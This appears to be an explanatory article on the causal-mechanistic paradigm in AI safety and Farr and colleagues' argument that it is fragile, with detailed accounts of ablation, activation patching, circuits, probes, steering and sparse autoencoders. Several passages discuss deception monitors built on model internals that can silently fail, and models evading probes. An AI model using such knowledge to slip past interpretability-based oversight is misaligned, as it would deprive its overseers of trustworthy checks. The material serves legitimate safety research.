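# The causal-mechanistic paradigm in AI safety, and the argument that it is dominant but fragile

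## What the causal-mechanistic paradigm claims

The causal-mechanistic paradigm is the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal components and use them to build precise explanations of what the system does. Matt Farr and several co-authors gave it this name in a 2025 position paper and a series of posts, *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*. They write from within AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and they argue that the field relies too heavily on this belief. Their main example is mechanistic interpretability, research that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained neural network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This appeals to safety researchers because an engineer who could follow a model's computation could check whether the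 model was deceiving its users without relying on its answers.

### What is inside a language model

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It first converts each token in the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains two kinds of components. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so that the vector at "she" can take on information from the name that "she" refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately, and its units are what people usually mean by neurons.

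Both blocks add their output to the vector they receive instead of replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling, a layer that receives *x* computes

*x′* = *x* + Attention(*x*), and then *x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*),

and passes *x″* to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every component can in principle draw on whatever any earlier component added, which is one reason why it is hard to say where in a network a given piece of work happens.

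A single neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function: *a* = *f*(*w*·*x* + *b*). Training sets *w* and *b*, which then stay fixed, while the activation *a* changes with every input. The weights start out random, and no one decides what a particular neuron or attention head is for. An algorithm measures how badly the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process a huge number of times.

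*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers can know every weight in a network, record every activation exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still not understand the system. A complete printout of the arithmetic for one input formally proves that the network gives that output, but it is not a good explanation. Decomposing a network into individual weights and operations is therefore trivial. The paradigm rests on the stronger hypothesis that the network can also be divided into other components that make its behaviour understandable to a person.

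### The definition, and a stronger version of it

Farr and his co-authors describe the belief that "we can decompose AI systems into smaller causal components" by studying how their computation is organised, and that we can then use those components to "reconstruct precise explanations of AI system behaviour". Safety depends mostly on the reconstruction, because a catalogue of parts that didn't help predict behaviour would be little use to someone deciding whether to release a model.

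They then restate the idea more strongly, saying that we can understand the outcomes that matter "if and only if we understand its inner structure". This means that understanding the structure is both sufficient and necessary for understanding the outcomes. The claim that it is necessary is much more demanding, because a single case of someone understanding an outcome without knowing the structure would refute it.

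For example, suppose a developer notices that a model writes insecure code more often when the request mentions a deadline, and confirms this by adding and removing the deadline in a few thousand otherwise identical requests. She has learnt something causal about the model's behaviour without examining its internals. Similarly, an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, describes explanations of disorders in terms of brain connectivity that leave out molecular and cellular detail. A defender of the "only if" could answer that the developer can predict the behaviour but does not understand it. That may be right, but it relies on a narrower meaning of "understand", and a safety team might reasonably settle for reliable prediction.

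The "if" may not hold either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that physicists do not generally know whether they can derive the laws of thermodynamics from the laws of particle physics, and that low-level facts about a network might likewise fail to yield the higher-level explanations people want. Still, this is the more plausible half of the claim, and the one safety researchers need.

Probably few people hold the full biconditional. Farr and his co-authors attach it to a passage in a 2024 review of the field by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, who observe that one can treat a network's graph of computations as a causal graph and intervene on it. This makes internal experiments possible, but it does not imply that they are sufficient, let alone necessary. In the project's research proposal, also titled *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, Farr grants that nobody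 expects to apply these techniques in isolation. The fair targets for criticism are therefore the "if" half of the claim and the word "precise".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, and add that one must also choose a metric for precision. An explanation good enough for steering or monitoring a model may be far too coarse for a guarantee about it.

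### Mechanisms and interventions

The term "causal-mechanistic" combines two ideas from the philosophy of science. The first is that an explanation should describe a mechanism, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver (2000) define as entities and activities organised so that they produce or maintain a phenomenon. To explain how a clock keeps time, for example, one names the parts, says what each does to the others, and shows how their arrangement moves the hands. The second is the continuity of the causal process, which Wesley Salmon had stressed earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from him the requirement that the chain from cause to effect should have no unexplained gaps. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) contrast mechanistic explanations, which show how a phenomenon arises, with covering laws, which only place it under a known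 regularity. They add that describing a language model as a next-token predictor, or as a great deal of matrix multiplication, merely re-describes what one wanted to explain.

The other idea, from James Woodward, is that a cause differs from a mere correlate because intervening on it changes the effect. In Millière and Buckner's version, *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if and only if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y*, or the probability distribution of *Y*, while every other variable in the system stays fixed. Judea Pearl supplied the notation and much of the mathematics. He distinguishes *P*(*Y* | *X* = *x*), the probability of *Y* among cases where *X* happens to have the value *x*, from *P*(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)), the probability of *Y* when someone intervenes to set *X* to *x*.

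The probability of an outcome given an observation can differ greatly from its probability given an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi imagine a seaside town where, after a reported shark attack, there is an 85% chance that ice cream sales will be above average (*P*(high sales | attack) = 0.85). Releasing a shark into the bay would not raise sales, because hot weather and crowded beaches lead to both the attacks and the high sales. The observational probability is enough to forecast sales, but someone who wants to change them needs the interventional one.

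Mechanism and intervention are separate ideas. Someone can learn that a switch turns on a light without knowing anything about the wiring, and a wiring diagram is only a candidate mechanism until someone checks it. Mechanistic interpretability aims for both, and neural networks suit it unusually well. Neuroscientists have to intervene with drugs, gene knockouts and light-sensitive proteins, but interpretability researchers can set any activation to any value. Activation patching, for example, replaces an activation with the matching value from a different input.

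Farr and his co-authors attack a well-known philosophical view. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein describes mechanistic theories as dominant in the philosophy of biology, neuroscience and cognitive science, but increasingly challenged over the past decade by critics who find them incoherent, trivial or remote from what working scientists mean by "mechanism".

### Four conditions on an explanation

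Building on this background, Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as belonging to mechanistic interpretability if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. For each condition, the table gives one example that meets it and one that doesn't. The examples for the ontic and causal-mechanistic conditions are Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own, while the network examples in the other two rows were added for illustration.

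| Condition | What it requires | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | The explanation concerns the network itself, without the software around it | Certain attention heads raise the probability of "B" after "ABABA" | The chatbot got the sum right because its software let it call a calculator |
| Ontic | The entities in the explanation are real | The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
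| Causal-mechanistic | The explanation goes step by step from cause to effect | The heated rod grew because its atoms vibrate harder and so sit further apart | The heated rod grew because all metals expand when heated |
| Falsifiable | Some possible result would count against it | Removing this attention head will lower the probability of "B" | The network stores the pattern somewhere, in some form |

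The conditions are independent. The tungsten explanation refers to real entities but leaves out every step between atoms and weight, so it is ontic without being causal-mechanistic. The aether explanation gives the steps but relies on something that doesn't exist.

The ontic condition is difficult to apply inside a network because nobody can look at a feature, a property that the network represents, as one can look at a gear. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues gave an account of "grokking", in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class this account as non-ontic because it relies on a hypothesised measure of how efficient a circuit is. They defend realism about features with an old argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations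 respond to interventions as they should, it would be something of a miracle if the explanation were wildly wrong. The argument has some force, but less where several different explanations pass the same tests.

They also hold explanations to a standard they call explanatory faithfulness. To meet it over a set of inputs, an explanation must yield intermediate values *s*ᵢ at each layer *i* that closely match the model's activations *x*ᵢ. An explanation that reproduces the model's outputs by different steps is faithful only to the model's behaviour. For example, a pocket calculator and a child with a pencil get the same answer to 17 × 23, but explaining how one does it doesn't explain how the other does.

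The model-level condition matters most for safety. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a historical contingency, because researchers could look for causal mechanisms in whole systems, including their tools, memory and sampling loops, but the field happened to settle on the network alone. They acknowledge that this is a limitation, since whole systems act in the world. When a system consists of several models working together, an account of each model may do little to explain the whole, much as an account of each bird does little to explain a flock.

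Ayonrinde and Jaburi also identify an assumption that Farr and his co-authors omit. The approach depends on people being able to grasp the important concepts inside a network, given enough time and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, offer it as a conjecture, and say they do not argue for it. If it fails, a network's structure could be perfectly stable and predictive of its behaviour, and researchers would still be unable to use it.

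### The claim and the community

The word "mechanistic" also names a group of people, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four uses. In the narrow technical sense, the word covers research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms. In the broad technical sense, it covers any description of a model's internals. The narrow cultural sense covers any research from the mechanistic interpretability community, which formed largely among people worried about existential risk from AI, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research. The term dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, used it to distinguish the study of circuits in image classifiers from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classification. When the community moved on to language models, it met an older group of researchers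 who already had similar aims and many of the same methods.

The causal-mechanistic paradigm corresponds to the narrow technical sense. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defines the field in nearly the same way, as explaining behaviour by uncovering causal mechanisms rather than relying only on correlations between inputs and outputs. But linguistically minded researchers ran causal experiments on individual neurons before anyone called the work mechanistic, and plenty of work under the label only describes what is inside a model. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that current mechanistic interpretability research rarely mentioned causality. Geiger goes through the same four senses in his lecture slides and calls the paradigm "emerging" in their title, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who counts papers by label to show that the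 paradigm is dominant will therefore include some that don't fit it and miss others that do.

Some researchers want an even stricter definition, under which only a complete causal pathway from input to output qualifies. This would exclude the induction-head explanation of the "ABABA" case, which is among the best-known findings in the field. An induction head looks for the earlier occurrences of "A" and, in combination with other heads, attends to what came next, which supports the prediction "B". As Saphra and Wiegreffe note, a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern and how it gets from attending to "B" to predicting it.

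Behavioural testing, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, falls outside the narrow technical sense. Millière and Buckner use an episode from 2023 to show its limits. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on false-belief tasks, which test whether one can attribute mistaken beliefs to other people. Tomer Ullman then changed small details of the tasks without changing the required inference, and performance fell sharply. GPT-3 is long obsolete, but it is still true that quite different internal processes can produce the same score. Behavioural testing can be causal, since changing one word of a prompt is an intervention, but mechanistic researchers intervene inside the model.

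The other related approach examines a model's internals, but only for correlations. A typical tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represented it.

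Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when an activation pattern *h*(*x*) represents a property *Z*. First, the pattern must carry information about *Z*, with mutual information *I*(*h*(*x*); *Z*) high enough to train a probe. Second, removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Third, inserting that information when the input lacks *Z* must predictably lead the model to treat the input as having *Z*. A probe can test only the first criterion, and the other two require interventions.

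Farr uses "mechanistic" more loosely than this, and the difference affects his case. In his research proposal, he applies the word to techniques that trace a high-level behaviour such as deception to its neural correlates and then intervene on them. He also treats linear probes and detectors of unusual inputs as resting on the same two assumptions as the other techniques. Under the narrow technical definition, a probe is a correlational tool. An experiment in which a model evades a probe is therefore evidence against monitoring with probes, but it needs further argument to count as evidence against causal explanation.

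### Where the critique came from

The critique and the philosophical work developed in contact with each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi thank Farr for comments on early drafts, and Farr lists Ayonrinde as one of his paper's reviewers. According to the proposal, the project began at AI Safety Camp 2024, in a group run by Sahil K, but in a later funding request on the grants platform Manifund, Farr dates it to MATS 6.0, a training programme for safety researchers. The first version, with Chris Pang and Sahil K as co-authors, was a poster at TAIS (2025), a one-day conference in Tokyo on 12 April. Farr wrote the expanded version with Aditya Prasad, Aditya Adiga, Jayson Amati and Sahil K. It runs to 12,700 words according to Groundless, the group most of the authors belong to. Iliad accepted it for the proceedings of its Odyssey 2025 conference, and the training organisation BlueDot put it on the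 syllabus of its technical AI safety course. The posts retell the argument in four parts, the last of which proposes an alternative called Live Theory.

### What "fragile" means

Calling the paradigm fragile means that its results depend on conditions that researchers do not control and that capable AI systems may alter. This differs from three other common criticisms of interpretability.

A team might identify the components it believes are responsible for deception in a model and build a monitor on them. The team's account is fragile if it is correct when the team signs off on it but stops being correct when the developer gives the model an external memory or switches to a new architecture, or when further training moves the same behaviour into components that nobody is watching. This is worse than an ordinary error because the monitor may continue to show no problem. A fragile account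 is different from one that is false because the components do something else, one that is incomplete because it covers only some of the ways the model deceives, or one that is finished two years after the company has replaced the model.

The distinction also determines which evidence is relevant. A method that explains only part of a model's behaviour is incomplete, and if two analyses of the same network contradict each other, at least one is mistaken or partial, but neither finding shows fragility. To show fragility, one has to take an explanation that works, change a condition that researchers could not have held fixed, and see the explanation fail. Researchers' control over such conditions is a matter of degree. Companies choose their architectures and could in principle keep them legible, but the safety researchers who study the models usually have no say in that choice.

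### The argument in premises

Farr and his co-authors spread their argument over a paper and several posts. Reduced to premises, it runs as follows.

1. AI safety research relies heavily on the causal-mechanistic paradigm.
2. The paradigm assumes fixity of structure: as capabilities grow, the structural properties of AI systems will stay stable enough for today's techniques to remain relevant.
3. The paradigm assumes reliability of extrapolation: known structural properties support reliable claims about whether a system is safe.
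4. More capable systems will break one or both of these assumptions.

Therefore, assurances of safety that rest on the paradigm alone are fragile.

The conclusion does not depend on Premise 1, but the premise shows why the conclusion matters. If it were false, an assurance based only on the paradigm would be just as fragile, but few people would be relying on one. Farr is thinking particularly of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The UK's AI safety institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all taken up the idea. Farr notes that many of the early sketches give mechanistic techniques a strong role, even though their authors admit that the techniques do not yet exist.

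Premise 2 has a stronger and a weaker version. Farr and his co-authors sometimes state the stronger one, a bet that there will be no substantial change of architecture or paradigm. That forecast looks doubtful, and interpretability researchers don't need to make it. The weaker version, given above, is the one worth testing. It requires only that the techniques stay relevant, so a new architecture counts against it only to the extent that the old tools can't be made to work there with reasonable effort.

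Premise 3 is the "if" from the biconditional, applied to safety. Farr thinks that it is already failing in present-day networks, which would make premise 4 partly a report and only partly a prediction. The prediction is stronger than it needs to be. Farr and his co-authors support it with scenarios they describe as plausible, which are better evidence for "may break" than for "will break". Since something can be fragile without ever breaking, "may break" is enough for the argument.

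The word "alone" limits the conclusion. Farr wants to quantify how far people can trust mechanistic interpretability so that they can supplement it properly, and he says he does not consider it worthless. A developer who already treats interpretability as one line of evidence among several could accept all four premises and change only the weight she gives it.

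## How interventions on components are used to explain a network

The weight interpretability deserves as evidence depends on what its experiments measure. In most of them, a researcher runs a network on some text, overwrites an internal value partway through, lets the computation finish, and records how the output changes.

### Reading the network as a causal graph

In most sciences, the hard part of causal inference is finding out which variables affect which. With a neural network, anyone can read this off the code, which specifies where each component gets its inputs and what function it applies to them. The computation graph is therefore also a causal graph, with components as nodes and an arrow from one component to another wherever the first's output feeds into the second. Each activation is given by an equation *h*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ(inputs to *i*). The intervention do(*h*ᵢ = *v*) replaces this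 equation with *h*ᵢ = *v*, where *v* is a constant, and leaves every other equation unchanged.

This graph rules out very little. Components add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so every attention head can affect every head in a later layer. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads. That makes 9,504 pairs in which one head can affect the other, not counting the MLPs or the different positions in the text. An explanation has to pick out the few components and connections that matter for a given behaviour, which researchers call a circuit.

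### Ablation

The simplest way to find out whether a component matters is to remove it. A researcher measures the model's average score on a set of prompts, replaces the component's output with a neutral value, and measures the score again. The drop in score is an estimate of what the component contributed.

The estimate depends on which value is treated as neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, depending on the prompt. Later layers may rely on it being about 10. Setting it to zero removes the information in the variation, but it also gives those layers a value they did not receive in training, and either change could cause the damage. Mean ablation avoids the unfamiliar value by using the average, 10. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, which is realistic but brings in information about the wrong text. Optimal ablation uses an algorithm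 to search for the constant that disturbs the model's output least.

A small drop does not prove that the component was idle, since other parts of the network sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Activation patching

Ablation measures what happens without a component. Activation patching measures how much of the difference between two prompts passes through it.

Take the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John". Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each token a raw score called a logit, and researchers often track the logit of the originally correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Suppose that this difference, "Mary" minus "John", is +4 on the clean prompt and −2 on the altered one. To test one attention head, the researcher

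1. runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the head's output,
2. runs it on the altered prompt, but overwrites the head's output with the saved one, and
3. lets all later components recompute and reads off the new score.

If the new score is +2.5, patching this head has restored (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 75% of the gap.

The calculation comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians developed for questions such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure. Geiger credits the mathematics to Robins and Greenland (1992) and Pearl (2001), and illustrates its use on language models with work by Vig and colleagues from 2020. Let *M*(*x*) be the head's normal output on prompt *x*, and let *Y*(*x*, *m*) be the score when the model reads *x* while the researcher holds the head's output at *m*. Then:

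- Total effect = *Y*(clean, *M*(clean)) − *Y*(altered, *M*(altered)) = 4 − (−2) = 6.
- Indirect effect = *Y*(altered, *M*(clean)) − *Y*(altered, *M*(altered)) = 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5.
- Direct effect = *Y*(clean, *M*(altered)) − *Y*(altered, *M*(altered)).

The indirect effect passes through the head, and the direct effect passes through all other paths. The 75% is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

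The other routes carry the remaining 25% only if the effects add up, as they would in a linear network. Measuring the direct effect takes a separate run on the clean prompt with the head's altered output. If this run scores +3, the direct effect is 5, and the two effects sum to 9.5, well above the total of 6. This can happen when the same information travels by two routes and either is nearly enough on its own. Restoring the head almost repairs the altered run, yet corrupting it lowers the clean run's score only from +4 to +3. So the 75% shows that the head's output is enough, in this setting, to bring back most of the preference for "Mary", but not that the model needs the head.

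The 75% is also not a share of the credit, because an early head that passes the information on and a later head that receives it could both score 75% for the same piece of work. Nor does the patch reveal anything the two prompts have in common, including whatever makes the model predict a name as the next word. The figure also depends on the scale. Converting the three scores into the probability of "Mary" as against "John" gives 98%, 12% and 92%, and on that scale the same patch restores 93% of the gap.

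### Path patching

A head that scores well might affect the output itself or might pass information to some later head. Path patching separates these routes. To measure how a sender *A* affects the output through a receiver *B*, the researcher

1. saves the activations from both prompts,
2. runs the altered prompt with *A*'s clean output, while freezing the other heads at their altered values, and records what *B* would now receive, and
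3. runs the altered prompt again with nothing changed except *B*'s input, which takes the recorded value, and lets everything after *B* recompute.

The change in the final score is the effect along the route from *A* to *B*. If the MLPs in between are also recomputed, an effect described as "from *A* to *B*" can pass through them in several steps.

Each of these measurements needs at least one run of the model, which becomes expensive when there are thousands of connections or millions of candidate components. Researchers often approximate instead. If a patch changes an activation from *a* to *a*\*, then

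change in score ≈ (*a*\* − *a*) · ∂*Y*/∂*a*,

and a single backward pass through the network supplies the derivative for every component at once. Researchers at OpenAI use this estimate to choose which features to investigate, on the grounds that those whose activations differ most between two models need not be the ones causing the behaviour. The approximation assumes that the score responds in a straight line, which is a poor assumption for large changes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give the example of an attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one word. A slight nudge has almost no effect on it, so the derivative is close to zero, even though removing the input altogether might have a large effect.

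### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

For some years, the best example of a finished explanation came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022). They used path patching to find out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of "gave".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the final scores and found "name movers", which attend to a name earlier in the sentence and raise its logit. They then looked for what steers the name movers towards Mary and found "S-inhibition" heads, which make the name movers less likely to attend to the repeated subject, John. The S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads.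 It includes negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which do the copying if someone ablates the main ones.

The explanation can be summarized as an algorithm: find the name that occurs twice, ignore it, and output the other one. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the circuit this explanation describes. In these tests, *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference when only the circuit *C* works normally and everything else is ablated, and *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference for the whole model.

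| Test | Requirement | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | A circuit that cannot do the task as the model does |
| Completeness | For every subset *K* of the circuit, *F*(*C* without *K*) is close to *F*(*M* without *K*) | A circuit that leaves out heads the model can fall back on |
| Minimality | For every head *v* in the circuit, there is some subset *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* changes the score a lot | A circuit padded with heads that do nothing |

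Completeness is the most demanding test. A circuit without the backup name movers could pass the faithfulness test, but if the main name movers were then removed, it would fail at the task while the whole model could still do it. Checking every subset of the circuit's 26 heads is impractical because there are about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested a selection. The circuit did well on many of them, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found subsets whose removal affected the circuit and the model differently, and they acknowledged that gaps remained.

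Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, have since measured how large one of these gaps is. They score faithfulness with a formula of the same form as the 75% calculation:

faithfulness = (score of circuit − score with everything ablated) / (score of model − score with everything ablated).

The same 26-head circuit scores 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation, so the score depends on the ablation method as well as the circuit. An automatically discovered circuit scored 1.486 under mean ablation, which means it favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. It is therefore a worse description of the model, even though it does the task better.

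Zhang and colleagues then separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong, so the circuit answers correctly on most of the prompts where the model errs. Averages over all prompts hide this because errors are rare. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts. The model often has little confidence in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance could flip its choice, but the gap in agreement on this task persisted when the researchers compared right and wrong answers given with similar confidence.

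The researchers located causes of the missing errors. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the circuit, which raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and reduced agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. In one case, the restored heads changed what the S-inhibition heads and name movers responded to, and the circuit then answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara", as the full model had.

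The 2022 explanation was therefore incomplete but not false. The finding matters for safety because safety teams often care about rare behaviour. A circuit for honest answers could score 0.956 and still leave out whatever produces the occasional lie.

### Testing an algorithm against the network

A circuit identifies the parts that matter, but an explanation should also describe what they compute. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a description. Researchers write down a simple causal model, claim that particular activations correspond to its variables, and check whether the network and the model respond the same way to matching interventions.

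An interchange intervention is activation patching with a definite prediction of the output. Suppose someone claims that a network adds three numbers by first computing *S* = *a* + *b* and then *S* + *c*. Take a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Under this claim, the source gives *S* = 9, and putting this into the base computation yields 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activation that supposedly holds *S* from the network's source run into its base run. If the claim is right, the network should output 12. If it still outputs 6, the activation makes no difference to the answer, and if it outputs 15, the copied activation carried the whole sum.

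A single success is weak evidence, though. A network that first computed *b* + *c* or *a* + *c* would also output 12 if the researcher copied that sum across by mistake, since 1 + 11 and 2 + 10 both equal 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) distinguishes these possibilities, because copying *a* + *b* still gives 12, while copying either of the other sums gives 15. Geiger considers designing such contrasts essential to uncovering complex algorithms. In one of his examples, a transformer that adds two-digit numbers supposedly has a variable for the carried 1. The base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the researcher has found the carry, replacing it should change the answer from 42 to 32, and getting this wrong answer, which the theory predicts in advance, would be much better evidence than getting a right one.

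Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs where the network and the simple model give the same output after matching swaps) / (all pairs tested).

The choice of inputs also affects the figure. If the base and the source have the same value of *S*, the swap should change nothing, so a network can pass the test without using the activation.

A variable is also unlikely to be stored in a single neuron. Suppose that one neuron holds *S* + *a*, another holds *S* − *a*, and later layers use their average. The neurons hold 4 and 2 for the base (1, 2, 3), and 13 and 5 for the source (4, 5, 6). Swapping only the first neuron gives 10.5 and swapping only the second gives 7.5, although the two neurons together encode *S*. Swapping their average gives 12, the result expected from swapping *S*.

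Distributed alignment search, which Geiger developed with colleagues, finds such combinations automatically. It rotates the activation vector with a matrix *R*, swaps the first *k* rotated coordinates, and rotates back:

*h*(new) = *R*ᵀ[*P R h*(source) + (*I* − *P*) *R h*(base)],

where *P* keeps the first *k* coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and *I* is the identity matrix. The network's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts *R* until the network's outputs after a swap match those of the simple model. A related method starts with a fixed list of features and learns only which of them to swap. Because training looks for a match, the accuracy only means something on pairs that the search did not see. Even then, a sufficiently flexible map may pass without having found anything real, and several different explanations may pass the same test.

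### Heads, neurons and directions

All these methods require researchers to first decide what the components are. Attention heads and neurons are the obvious choice because the architecture already defines them, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the usual explanation that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

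Neurons once seemed unsuitable as circuit components, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as those made of learned features. On a subject-verb agreement task, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice. Individual neurons may still be hard to describe in words, so even a small circuit can be hard to understand.

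If a concept is spread over many neurons, it may correspond to a direction in activation space. Researchers can look for this direction with a linear probe, which fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) predicts whether a property is present, where *h* is the activation vector and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. In Geiger's example, a model asked "How was your sister's wedding?" might reply "Wonderful!" or "Horrible." depending on which direction the researcher adds to its activations.

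Steering, or adding a direction to *h*, tests a correlation by intervening on the model. To remove the direction instead, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it: *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*/‖*w*‖². If steering changes the reply, the direction can influence the output, but the model may not use it without the intervention. Strong enough steering can also break the model. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, accounts for this by having language models rate each reply for coherence, relevance to the prompt and the intended effect. It then takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply that fails completely on any of them scores zero.

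### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Probes can only find properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large list of features from the activations themselves. It computes

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Df* + *c*,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *f* lists how active each feature is, and each column of *D* is the direction for one feature. Training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the activation *x*, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. If it works, a vector of several thousand unreadable numbers becomes a short list of active features, each of which a person can try to name by looking at the texts that activate it.

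In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in the usual way, but used such features in place of heads and neurons. However, the autoencoder copies activations imperfectly, which is a problem. In a test that Bushnaq and colleagues cite, researchers replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder that had 16 million features. The resulting model was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget. GPT-4 is an old model now, but the example shows that a small copying error can greatly reduce performance.

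An autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the layer computes that representation. A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it imitates the computation by learning to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones.

In 2025, researchers began to use these replacements to draw attribution graphs. For a single prompt, they freeze the attention patterns, so that one feature's influence on another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. They then prune the weak connections, which leaves a directed graph of the features responsible for an output and for each other. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) call this graph a feature circuit in *circuit-tracer*. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a feature for Michael Jordan and one for sport combine into something like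 "discussion about basketball", which makes the next word easier to predict.

These graphs are much easier to read than a list of heads, but they describe the replacement model, which may reach the same output by different steps. Researchers therefore have to check that suppressing a feature in the original model has the predicted effect. The graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for everything the transcoders failed to reproduce. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, these unlabelled nodes often carry a substantial part of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual inputs. Because the analysis freezes the attention patterns, it does not explain why the model attended where it did.

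### Decomposing the weights

A network's weights carry out its computation, and its activations are the results. Since 2025, one group of researchers has tried to decompose the weights directly. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) looked for pieces that add up to the original weights, are as simple as possible, and are needed only a few at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the search more efficient by training a second network to predict which pieces can be removed on a given input. The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from Bushnaq and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere.

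VPD writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices plus a small remainder:

*W* = Σ *u*_c *v*_cᵀ + Δ.

Each piece reads one direction, *v*_c, from its input and writes one direction, *u*_c, to its output. The second network assigns each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. The researchers then multiply the piece by some number *m* between *g* and 1, so they leave a piece with importance 1 unchanged and can shrink one with importance 0 by any amount. The model's output should hardly change, whichever permitted combination of multipliers they choose.

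The words "whichever combination" make this much stricter than ordinary ablation. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant in a test that ablates everything outside the circuit at once. The output would change if only one were removed. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so VPD uses an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the most damaging combination, and trains the decomposition to withstand it. Some earlier methods also trained an algorithm to choose which parts of a network to ablate, but they tested only the ablation it chose, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it very unlikely that the results would withstand an adversary.

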